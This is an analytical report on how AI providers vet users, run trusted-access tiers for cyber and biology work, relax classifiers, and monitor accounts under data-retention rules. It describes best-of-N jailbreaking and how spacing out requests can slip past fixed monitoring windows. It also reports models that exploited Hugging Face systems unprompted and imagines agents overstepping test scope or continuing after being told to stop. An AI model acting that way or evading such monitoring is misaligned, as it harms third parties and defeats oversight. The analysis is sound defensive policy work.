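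A passport check on the contractor would presumably have found nothing wrong. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had approved, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. Verifying a company does little to identify which of its employees might share access with friends.

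Providers can limit how many insiders have access and what they can do with it. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and administrators turn it on for particular people or projects. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to run background checks, use devices they control, and restrict outgoing network connections. But the organisations themselves attest to these measures, so Anthropic still relies on their honesty and competence.

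### Privacy and fairness

Identity checks create collections of images of passports and faces that criminals would like to steal. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that contracts restrict what Persona can do with them, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them or use them to train models. Keeping fewer copies reduces the risk of theft. But Anthropic staff can still view the records, including the images, through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal.

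Using an outside company also means trusting its security. The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, reported that researchers had found 53 megabytes of unprotected Persona source maps, files that reveal a program's code rather than its users' passports. The researchers said the system screens selfies with facial recognition and can report suspicious activity to federal authorities. A 2025 breach linked to a different supplier, the analytics company Mixpanel, exposed OpenAI customers' names and email addresses, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026).

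Some developers object to the data collection itself. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, that Persona can keep face scans for up to three years and that its customers can retrieve the details of a user's ID. Anthropic's age checks collect much less. The company's *Age assurance on Claude* says that another vendor, Yoti, deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

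Identity checks for restricted models could move closer to that design, but they can't copy it fully, because somebody has to keep a record to enforce a limit of one account per person or to recognise someone returning after a ban. The vendor could keep an encrypted identifier instead of the images, although this would make it harder to review a disputed decision.

The requirements also exclude some legitimate users. People whose only valid ID is digital or a temporary paper document can't pass either company's check, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Forrester adds that some countries may lack suitable hardware keys, and that people with limited vision or dexterity may find them difficult to use. OpenAI's partner Yubico sold a pack of two keys for $68, a modest cost for most professionals but a larger burden for a volunteer in a poor country.

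Rules can also conflict. The forum user who failed verification had a work account that was ineligible for the extra security OpenAI requires of individuals, so support staff suggested a personal email address. That would allow the stronger login but remove the visible link to the user's employer.

Researchers who work under pseudonyms face a different problem, because the provider learns their real names and could be forced to disclose them. Providers can answer that anyone who declines the check for restricted access can still use the general models. That is reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities, but the argument weakens as providers require verification for more kinds of useful work. It also doesn't apply when Anthropic asks for ID because an account looks suspicious, since a user who refuses loses the account.

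Some of the harm falls on people who never wanted to use the model. Qian warns that anyone who collects faces to open AI accounts can reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the people whose faces were collected may have to deal with the consequences.

### The comparison with banks

Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* places OpenAI's checks in the same trend as know-your-customer rules, which require banks to identify their clients. Banks also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, because they don't expect a passport to expose a money launderer. The identity check gives investigators a name to start from. An AI provider can use identity in the same way if it also watches how accounts behave.

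The sale of verified accounts is also a problem for both systems. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a website selling TikTok accounts in bulk, including some that had apparently passed China's real-name registration.

The comparison with banks is weaker after the provider has answered a request. A bank transfer usually goes to an account that another bank has checked, so investigators can follow the money and sometimes freeze it. An AI provider can't see where an answer goes or take it back. Anthropic found one account that passed along requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. AI providers may also have fewer chances to notice misuse, because someone seeking dangerous knowledge may need only a few answers, while a launderer usually has to keep moving money.

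Banks can also tolerate more failures than AI developers can. If banks miss some launderers, the rules still make laundering slower and more expensive. Missing a single customer who is trying to build a biological weapon could do far more harm.

Finally, banks and their competitors work under the same laws, with regulators who inspect them and official bodies that receive their reports. AI companies largely choose their own checks, and a customer who fails one company's checks can try another company. The platform serving virologists automatically sent requests that Claude would refuse to answer to a competitor's model. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers affected, but there was no equivalent of a banking regulator to make them apply the same checks.

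## Running a trusted-access programme

A trusted-access programme relaxes some safeguards for vetted users on stated conditions. An identity check establishes who a user is, but whoever runs the programme must still decide what counts as evidence of legitimate work and which safeguards to relax for users who provide it.

### From invited partners to open applications

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, after OpenAI's February pilot. The company chose about 50 partners itself and gave them Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when the company added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

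Anthropic chose partners whose software would cause the most damage if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving these partners the model meant that each repair would protect the most people, but it left out nearly everyone else. Anthropic said in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and two hundred partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

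Anthropic also said on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough to offer such hacking ability to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 and avoided the problem by blocking most of that ability for everyone, including defenders, so defenders who wanted it back needed a way to apply for access.

On 10 August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic introduced three tiers on 6 October. For the previous six months, it had run Glasswing alongside a separate programme for vetted security professionals, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the new tiers as a merger of the two programmes. The older verification programme had covered only Opus and Sonnet models, while every new tier includes Mythos.

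A good argument for expanding quickly is that other companies may soon release similar models. Anthropic predicted in June that many would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. Restricting access gives a head start only to the defenders who can get access.

### The current tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic divide cybersecurity work in roughly the same way. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access cover tasks such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking reported flaws. Daybreak Red and Red Team Access also cover authorised attacks, including exploit development. Anthropic's Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks.

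| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence | User limit | Target review time | Work for clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and intended use | Not stated | Not stated | Through the partner programme |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Not stated | Not stated | Through the partner programme |
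| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check and a description of the security work | No default limit for organisations | Two days | Needs separate approval |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of offensive security work and stricter internal controls | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer | Needs separate approval |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | 25 | None | Needs separate approval |

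Anthropic publishes the documents it will accept for Red Team Access, so honest applicants can see what their applications lack, but fraudsters can also see what to forge. OpenAI describes its criteria more broadly and includes the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Broader criteria give reviewers more freedom but could favour well-known companies over equally careful small ones.

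User limits matter because every additional person is another possible thief or careless colleague. Suppose one approved user in 100,000 would misuse the access, and 1,000 organisations each fill 75 places. The chance that the programme includes at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁷⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 53%

With 25 places per organisation, the chance falls to about 22%. The misuse rate is invented, but the calculation shows why it makes sense for the most permissive tier to have the lowest limit. Defense Access is much looser. On Anthropic's Team plan it applies to everyone in the organisation, so a company can't limit it to its security staff.

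### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with six employees wants to use Claude for a simulated attack on a regional hospital. The firm needs Red Team Access, which is available only to customers on an Enterprise plan or with direct access for their own software. The hospital can't apply on the firm's behalf, because Anthropic wants the tester to apply.

An established firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name. This could be a testing accreditation, or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The six-person firm has nothing of this kind, so it must provide all of the following:

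- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A firm founded six months ago would fail the first requirement no matter how experienced its staff were, but it could still qualify by finding a flaw and getting credit for it.

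These requirements make fraud slower and more expensive, but a patient criminal group could meet them. It could register a company, wait a year and hire certified testers who thought the work was genuine. In 2018 the US Justice Department said that the hacking group FIN7 had recruited people through a sham security company, Combi Security. The redacted document is probably the weakest evidence, because the redactions may remove the details a reviewer needs to check it.

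The firm then waits at least two weeks. If it already meets the requirements for Defense Access, it gets that tier in the meantime and can use Claude to check suspected flaws, but not to develop attacks. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can reapply after seven days.

The first approval doesn't cover the hospital contract. By default, Anthropic's tiers allow only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting within the rules of each bounty scheme. To work for clients, the firm needs a second approval, which it can request only after receiving the first. The second review takes about another week, bringing the total to about three weeks even if both reviews are on time. The firm must also apply separately for each service it offers, so approval for penetration testing wouldn't let it use Claude to help clients respond to a break-in.

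For this contract, the firm would apply to run what Anthropic calls a managed service. Its staff would operate Claude, review the results and send the hospital a finished report. The hospital could not prompt the model or see its raw output. This protects against a malicious client, but a six-person firm may not have time for the reviews.

Finally, an administrator has to turn on the access. In Anthropic's developer console, the firm puts its approved testers in a separate workspace and turns off long-lived API keys. Every administrator counts towards the 75-person limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. A team of six won't reach the limit, but a large bank could lose access during an emergency by adding one administrator too many.

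OpenAI's rules are harder for this firm to interpret. They let Daybreak users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they also prohibit using Daybreak for customers. A penetration test for a hospital seems to fall under both rules. OpenAI directs companies with client-facing work to a partner programme, which may be the firm's safest option.

According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners can use the models in services for clients but can't pass on direct access. Partners agree on the limits of each job with the client and review findings before anyone acts on them. The named partners include Accenture, IBM, PwC and the security company CrowdStrike. Small firms can ask to join, but a hospital may have to hire a large consultancy until the local testers it already knows are accepted.

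### What approval changes technically

A provider can give an approved user more help by relaxing the classifiers around a model or by offering a model trained to refuse less often. Anthropic relaxes the classifiers for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI does the same for Daybreak Blue, and for Daybreak Red it both relaxes the classifiers and trains the model to refuse less often.

The results of OpenAI's test of advanced attack requests help to separate the two effects.

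| Model | Standard outer safeguards | Approved access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, retrained for security work | No published figure | 95.0% |

For these requests, an exemption from the classifiers on its own had almost no effect on the completion rate, but switching to the retrained model raised it by 93 percentage points.

Sol refused about 98% of the requests without the outer safeguards, so they had very few answers left to block, and the result doesn't show that they are weak. They may have stopped about a quarter of those answers, but the numbers are too small to be sure. In a test of 200 requests, the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% would be a single request. To measure how much the outer safeguards can stop, OpenAI would need to test them with GPT-5.6-Cyber, the combination missing from the table.

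Relaxing trained refusals was expensive for OpenAI, which had to train, evaluate and maintain another model for its approved users. Its earlier attempt, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the requests, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing legitimate work. A model with fewer refusals is also more dangerous if someone steals its parameters, because the thief doesn't have to train the refusals away.

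OpenAI designed the test, and the score is how often a model responds. It doesn't measure whether the answers worked or whether a real user would have had permission to ask. One sample request is for a tool that gets around a password prompt on Apple computers and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A tester might need this tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a criminal could use it to steal session tokens.

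The request mentions no client or permission, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The other models shown, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, refused. The 95% rate is therefore useful to an authorised tester but also to the wrong person if they get access, which makes OpenAI's checks before approving a customer more important.

The 2.0% rate understates how much help Daybreak Blue users can get with attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue access outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting. The same model can refuse nearly every request in one test and write exploits in another, so the wording and setting of a task probably have a large effect on whether it helps.

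GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored below Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. A security team that mostly reviews code may therefore be better off with the general-purpose model.

OpenAI's software lets approved users turn on Daybreak for particular requests, so they don't have reduced safeguards all the time. A developer can use the reduced safeguards to test a flaw and the standard ones for everything else. This limits the damage if someone takes over a program that does routine work, as long as that program can't turn Daybreak on itself.

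Blue approval also doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. On Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red users get fewer refusals. A defender with Blue access has to choose between a stronger model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less.

### Trusted access for biology

Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program doesn't lift the company's biology safeguards, so a penetration tester can't use it to get help with virology.

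OpenAI offers life scientists several access routes. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised research model in April, which OpenAI opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier supports everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier gives a smaller group the newest model, with different biological safeguards and less strict monitoring. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review.

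Laboratories at US universities can apply through their principal investigator, the scientist who leads the lab. A university email address isn't enough to qualify, and approval covers only the lab that applied. Approved labs may not give outsiders access through their own products.

Organisations that want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general-purpose models can apply through a separate programme. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission and proof that the applicant can act for the institution. Applicants also confirm on the form that they have ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected unauthorised access or misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

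Applicants, except some government bodies, also agree to cover the cost of certain legal claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. This gives institutions a financial reason to supervise their staff, although no university could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

Anthropic opened its biology programme later. In August, it still limited biologists to its Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme it was developing with the US government. Since November, it has invited researchers to apply for Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program. It says only vetted organisations receive access, but its public description gives much less detail about the required evidence than its cybersecurity guidance does.

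The delay hindered researchers, but perhaps less than the gap between the products suggests. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards. For this kind of work, approved users may benefit more from fewer restrictions than from a better model.

### Why legitimacy is harder to establish in biology

In cybersecurity, the owner of a system can permit an attack on it. If a hospital authorises a test of its systems, it accepts most of the risk, and the testing firm has a contract to show the provider. In biology, no one can give similar permission on behalf of everyone a dangerous virus might infect, so a provider has to judge the institution requesting access and its reasons for doing the research.

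The approved uses in OpenAI's special-access programme for life scientists include vaccine development, genomics and biosecurity research. An attacker could claim many of these purposes, but OpenAI says it also considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls. Approved users can get more detail on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case that shows how hard the judgement can be. One researcher in an unsupported region reached Claude through servers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Anthropic also found a platform that served virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers hid the purpose of their work.

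A trusted-access programme could easily reject the automatically generated account. The virologists would be harder to assess if they applied openly through their institutions. Military laboratories also work on vaccines and ways to detect biological attacks, so whether an applicant has military or civilian connections doesn't prove their intent.

Legitimate security researchers can often point to a public record of their work. If a researcher reports a flaw and the software company fixes it, the company can confirm that the report was useful. Biologists can show publications and grants, but these mostly prove that they are competent.

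### Why biological harm is harder to repair

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, but there is no equivalent way to protect people from a pathogen. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and health services then had to vaccinate people one at a time.

Defenders who use AI to find software flaws can remove opportunities for attackers. If the hospital's testers find a flaw and the manufacturer repairs it, an attacker with the same model can no longer exploit the flaw against anyone who has installed the repair. Expanding a cybersecurity programme can therefore reduce the damage that a mistaken approval would cause. Biological research can produce vaccines and better tests, but approving more honest laboratories doesn't prevent a mistakenly approved one from making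 a dangerous virus.

The difference has limits, because an attack on a hospital can kill patients before anyone patches the software, and a patch can't recover stolen medical records. Many organisations take months to install patches. But a mistaken approval in biology could do far more damage, which justifies smaller programmes and more supervision. The potential for such damage also makes delays in approving vaccine researchers harmful, because their work is one of the few ways to reduce it.

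### Approved users who still can't work

Approved users can still have legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic warns that members of its cybersecurity programme may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier permits. Some blocks happen because an administrator hasn't turned on access or the user is in the wrong workspace, and others are false positives.

A third-party website hosts what appears to be a September email from Anthropic's safeguards team about this problem. In it, Anthropic (2026) tells the customer to check that the right organisation was approved, and then to report suspected false positives through a form. Anthropic adds that ransomware development stays blocked whatever the customer's status. OpenAI asks customers in the same position to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

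These procedures may improve the classifiers, but they are too slow for someone dealing with a break-in. A security team that depends on one provider could lose its best tool during an attack, so it would be sensible to test the approved account on realistic tasks beforehand and keep another tool ready. The companies could also publish how often they block approved users by mistake. Defenders would learn more from that than from the number of organisations admitted.

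### Defenders with nobody to apply

Many organisations that need help don't have anyone who could use an approved account. A small water company may have no security team, and a volunteer may maintain software that thousands of businesses use. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access, but this helps only those who have time to use it.

The first 50 Glasswing partners found an average of at least 200 serious flaws each. A volunteer repairing two a week would need almost two years to fix 200. Todd reports that experts see repair as the bottleneck, and Anthropic made the same point in June. Giving a struggling maintainer a better way to find flaws may only lengthen the backlog of repairs.

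Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that critical infrastructure and open-source software were severely short of resources. The company launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission to offer more direct help. One part provides models, engineers and threat research to people who protect infrastructure. Another offers free, regular scans to open-source projects and is meant to propose patches as well as find flaws.

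This approach seems to suit small defenders better than expecting each of them to join a trusted-access programme. A maintainer can receive a proposed repair without learning to operate a hacking model, and Anthropic doesn't have to give them direct access to the model. But someone still has to check that the patch works and doesn't break anything else. The scans will help most if Anthropic measures how many flaws projects fix.

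### The risks of reducing safeguards

An account with reduced safeguards is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. Outsiders who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access got a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that some attempted misuse has involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring how customers use the models.

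A provider that relaxes a classifier for an approved tester may also lose some protection against the model's own behaviour. An agent might attack a system that nobody asked it to attack, and the classifier, though designed to stop malicious customers, might have blocked that attack.

An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was a warning of this danger. OpenAI models exploited the company's systems without a malicious customer directing them. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but in the same announcement it warned that running models with reduced safeguards created risks from both misuse and misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended.

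Vetting customers does not prevent misalignment. Even if the hospital's testers are honest, skilled and fully authorised, their agent could follow a network connection into a neighbouring clinic that never agreed to a test. The firm therefore needs to control what the agent does as well as who can use it.

OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run agents in isolated environments, specify which systems the agents may access, and monitor what they do. It also strongly encourages customers to use a feature that checks actions requiring extra permissions before the agent carries them out. The feature can block actions that pose a significant risk of destruction.

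Complete isolation works for analysing a copy of a program, but not for testing the hospital's live network. There, the firm could allow connections only to addresses named in the contract and require a person to approve any action that might interrupt patient care. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to control outgoing connections, which should help if the limits are narrow enough. Both approaches leave much of the work to the customer, and a six-person firm may be much better at breaking into networks than at supervising an AI agent that does so.

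## Watching accounts over time and keeping the data to do it

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project if someone splits it into harmless-looking parts. In an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters, described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Someone who works in security might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

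They could also be an ordinary week's work for the firm testing the hospital. Reading several conversations together makes a plan easier to see but doesn't show whether the system's owner agreed to it.

Repeated attempts can also give an attacker away. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to the same prompt and submits it again, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

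1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average, though, the classifier would block 99 variations before the first success. A provider that discards each exchange after checking it will treat the hundredth attempt like the first, but keeping a record should let it notice the pattern much sooner.

The same monitoring can catch an agent that goes against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. The later actions may look fine to a monitor that doesn't have access to the instruction.

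### From flags to a suspended account

Most flags are false alarms, so one flag is weak evidence about an account, but several are stronger evidence. Suppose an ordinary account makes 1,000 exchanges a month, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm. It would average one false alarm every two months, and the chance of five or more in a month would be about one in 5,800. Among a million such accounts, about 170 would reach five by chance that month.

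A fixed limit would also treat some professions unfairly. If biologists get false alarms on 5% of their exchanges, a biologist who has 1,000 exchanges a month would average 50 false alarms. It makes more sense to compare an account with others doing similar work, or with its own past behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time, so a sudden change in behaviour may be the only sign of a stolen login.

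The provider then groups related activity. Shared payment details or synchronised requests can link accounts that belong to one operation. When a business builds a product on Claude, however, requests from many people arrive through one account. Anthropic suggests that the business attach a hashed ID to each user's requests, which is a code that stays the same for that user without revealing who they are. Anthropic can then trace a violation to one user, and the business can remove that person. The IDs are optional, but without them Anthropic may have to choose between tolerating the misuse and suspending the business's entire account.

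Next, software or a person decides whether the activity is misuse. Under Anthropic's standard rules for its most capable models, no employee can read stored conversations by default. If the automated systems flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a service through which businesses use models from several developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may email a customer to ask about suspicious use. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer broke the rules or doesn't reply, so a company that followed the rules could lose access because nobody read the email.

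*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. No check on a single exchange could have shown the whole operation. Pogorelec doesn't explain what first exposed it, so the case is better evidence that monitoring across sessions is necessary than that such monitoring works.

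The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February are clearer evidence that monitoring can work, because the company looked for links between the fraudulent accounts. But copying a model takes an enormous number of requests, so it is easier to spot than an attempt to get a few answers about a pathogen.

### The 30-day rule

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers. It can still run classifiers while it processes a request, but it cannot compare that request with earlier ones.

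On 9 June 2026, the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the affected models, which now include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, and businesses could keep zero retention on older Claude models.

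Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has argued for storing data for a meaningful period, but not for 30 days in particular. A patient attacker can get around any fixed period by spreading requests out. Suppose the monitoring can detect a project only when five related requests are in storage together, because none is suspicious enough to flag alone. Someone who sends one every eight days will never have more than four in storage. A project of 20 requests would then take 152 days, so the rule would slow this attacker considerably without catching them. Longer storage would slow them further but expose more of every honest customer's data.

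Many regulated businesses said they couldn't use the models on these terms. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its customers and change its contracts with them. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so letting even one Anthropic reviewer see them could be a problem.

In June, InfoQ (2026) described concern among businesses that had chosen Bedrock because of where it kept their data, since using Fable 5 meant turning on a setting that permitted sharing with the model's developer. AWS has since changed this. AWS's *Data retention* states that the stored data stay within AWS, that AWS staff do any human review, and that Anthropic doesn't receive the content. Customers still have to agree to possible review by AWS before using Fable 5 or 5.1.

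For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. This is much less intrusive than storing everything, but it would not help with Houze's example if each question passed the classifier, because AWS would have no record of the first question when the second arrived.

Anthropic said in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. OpenAI announced its alternative the following week. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presents as a response to customers' objections.

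Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention. This is hard to reconcile with the August report, which called storage "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests. The exemption covers only customers' internal applications, Anthropic can withdraw it, and the classifiers still run. But Anthropic had given stolen business credentials as one reason for monitoring, and a thief using an exempt company's credentials would be exempt too. In its early November documentation, AWS gave 31 December 2026 as the exemption's end date on Bedrock.

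### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves the stored conversations into the customer's cloud account. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the access logs. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. Anthropic says the design requires no review by its employees. In its September announcement, it says flags go to the customer and does not mention receiving a copy. For Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring and the data stay within that company's systems.

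Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a customer must choose all three to get the full design. Anthropic doesn't charge for the design, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for it.

More than 100 businesses helped with the design, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Help Net Security cautions that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. A bank already has people who investigate security alerts around the clock, but a smaller company may have to hire them or leave the alerts unread.

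The system is now available to some customers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that businesses could keep prompts and answers on their own servers. The next day, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, described the release as a public beta. Eligible organisations receive instructions for joining, and support for Microsoft's Foundry platform will come later.

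### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August for eligible businesses and developers. With zero retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

The main difference from Anthropic's design is that when the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the flagged content unless the customer shares it. The one exception, which already applied to zero-retention customers, is for images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images so that staff can review them and make the reports the law requires.

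It is less clear who can use this system today. In August, OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing as a data control, which suggests the rollout has begun. The white paper does not seem to have been published. A business should check with OpenAI before relying on the feature.

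| | Anthropic's standard 30-day storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sit | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI in a planned option |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer, including for content stored with OpenAI |
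| What the provider's staff learn | Can read flagged conversations | Flags go to the customer | Category and severity of the alert |
| Who can read the content | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta for eligible organisations | Listed in documentation, extent of access unclear |

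### What the designs can detect

All three arrangements can detect a pattern within one customer's traffic. Patterns across customers are harder to see when each customer stores its own data. If the political hacker who switched between stolen API keys had taken them from ten companies with separate storage, each company would have held a tenth of the evidence. Central storage lets a provider compare all ten. OpenAI might notice similar alerts from several customers at once, but only if each part of the campaign was suspicious enough to cause an alert.

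OpenAI and Anthropic both cite coordination across accounts as a reason for monitoring. But neither announcement explains how the software would link accounts belonging to different customers, and neither gives figures for how much misuse the software catches or how many honest customers it flags. So there is no public evidence that either system detects as much misuse as central storage does.

The length of the monitoring window also matters. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone sending private data to an AI company should ask where the company stores it, for how long and for what purpose. The announcements are clearest about where. Anthropic doesn't give the length of its rolling window, and OpenAI's preview gives no storage period. Keeping these details secret makes it harder for attackers to time their requests, but also harder for customers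 to judge how much protection the monitoring provides.

### Checking the privacy promise

The monitoring software can read conversations even when customers hold the encryption keys, because it has to process readable text to analyze its meaning. Customers are promised that only the software will read the text, so they need to know which program is running, what it sends out and who can change it.

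Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and says the difficulty is verifying it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade news report, he also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. "Zero retention" in these designs therefore means the provider's staff hold no readable copy, but a record still exists somewhere.

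Technical methods can make the promise easier to check. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that is meant to be closed even to the machine's operator. With remote attestation, the hardware produces evidence of exactly which program is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. OpenAI's August preview does not specify whether Private Safety Processing uses them.

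Tetali lists software updates among the remaining problems. A customer might verify a detector and find a different one running a week later. But requiring the customer's approval for every update would slow the provider's response to new kinds of attack.

### When the customer is the suspect

Anthropic's design works best when the customer is a victim. If someone steals a bank's credentials, the bank wants to know, and its staff are well placed to tell whether an employee sent a strange request. The same is true when an agent breaks into a database nobody asked it to touch.

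A dishonest customer is a much harder case. If criminals got access through a sham security company, the alerts would go to them and show them which activity the monitoring had detected. Whoever controls the storage and the keys might also delete records or cut the software off. A provider could suspend any customer whose records become unavailable, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe such a rule. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces the risk if the checks on those organisations are good.

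OpenAI depends less on the customer's honesty because it receives its own signal and can suspend an account without the customer's help. But a category and a severity are weak evidence for suspending an account. A severe cybersecurity alert could come from a criminal or from the firm testing the hospital's network with permission. To appeal, the firm might have to show OpenAI what it found there, which its contract with the hospital may forbid.

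## Testing the safeguards and responding when one is bypassed

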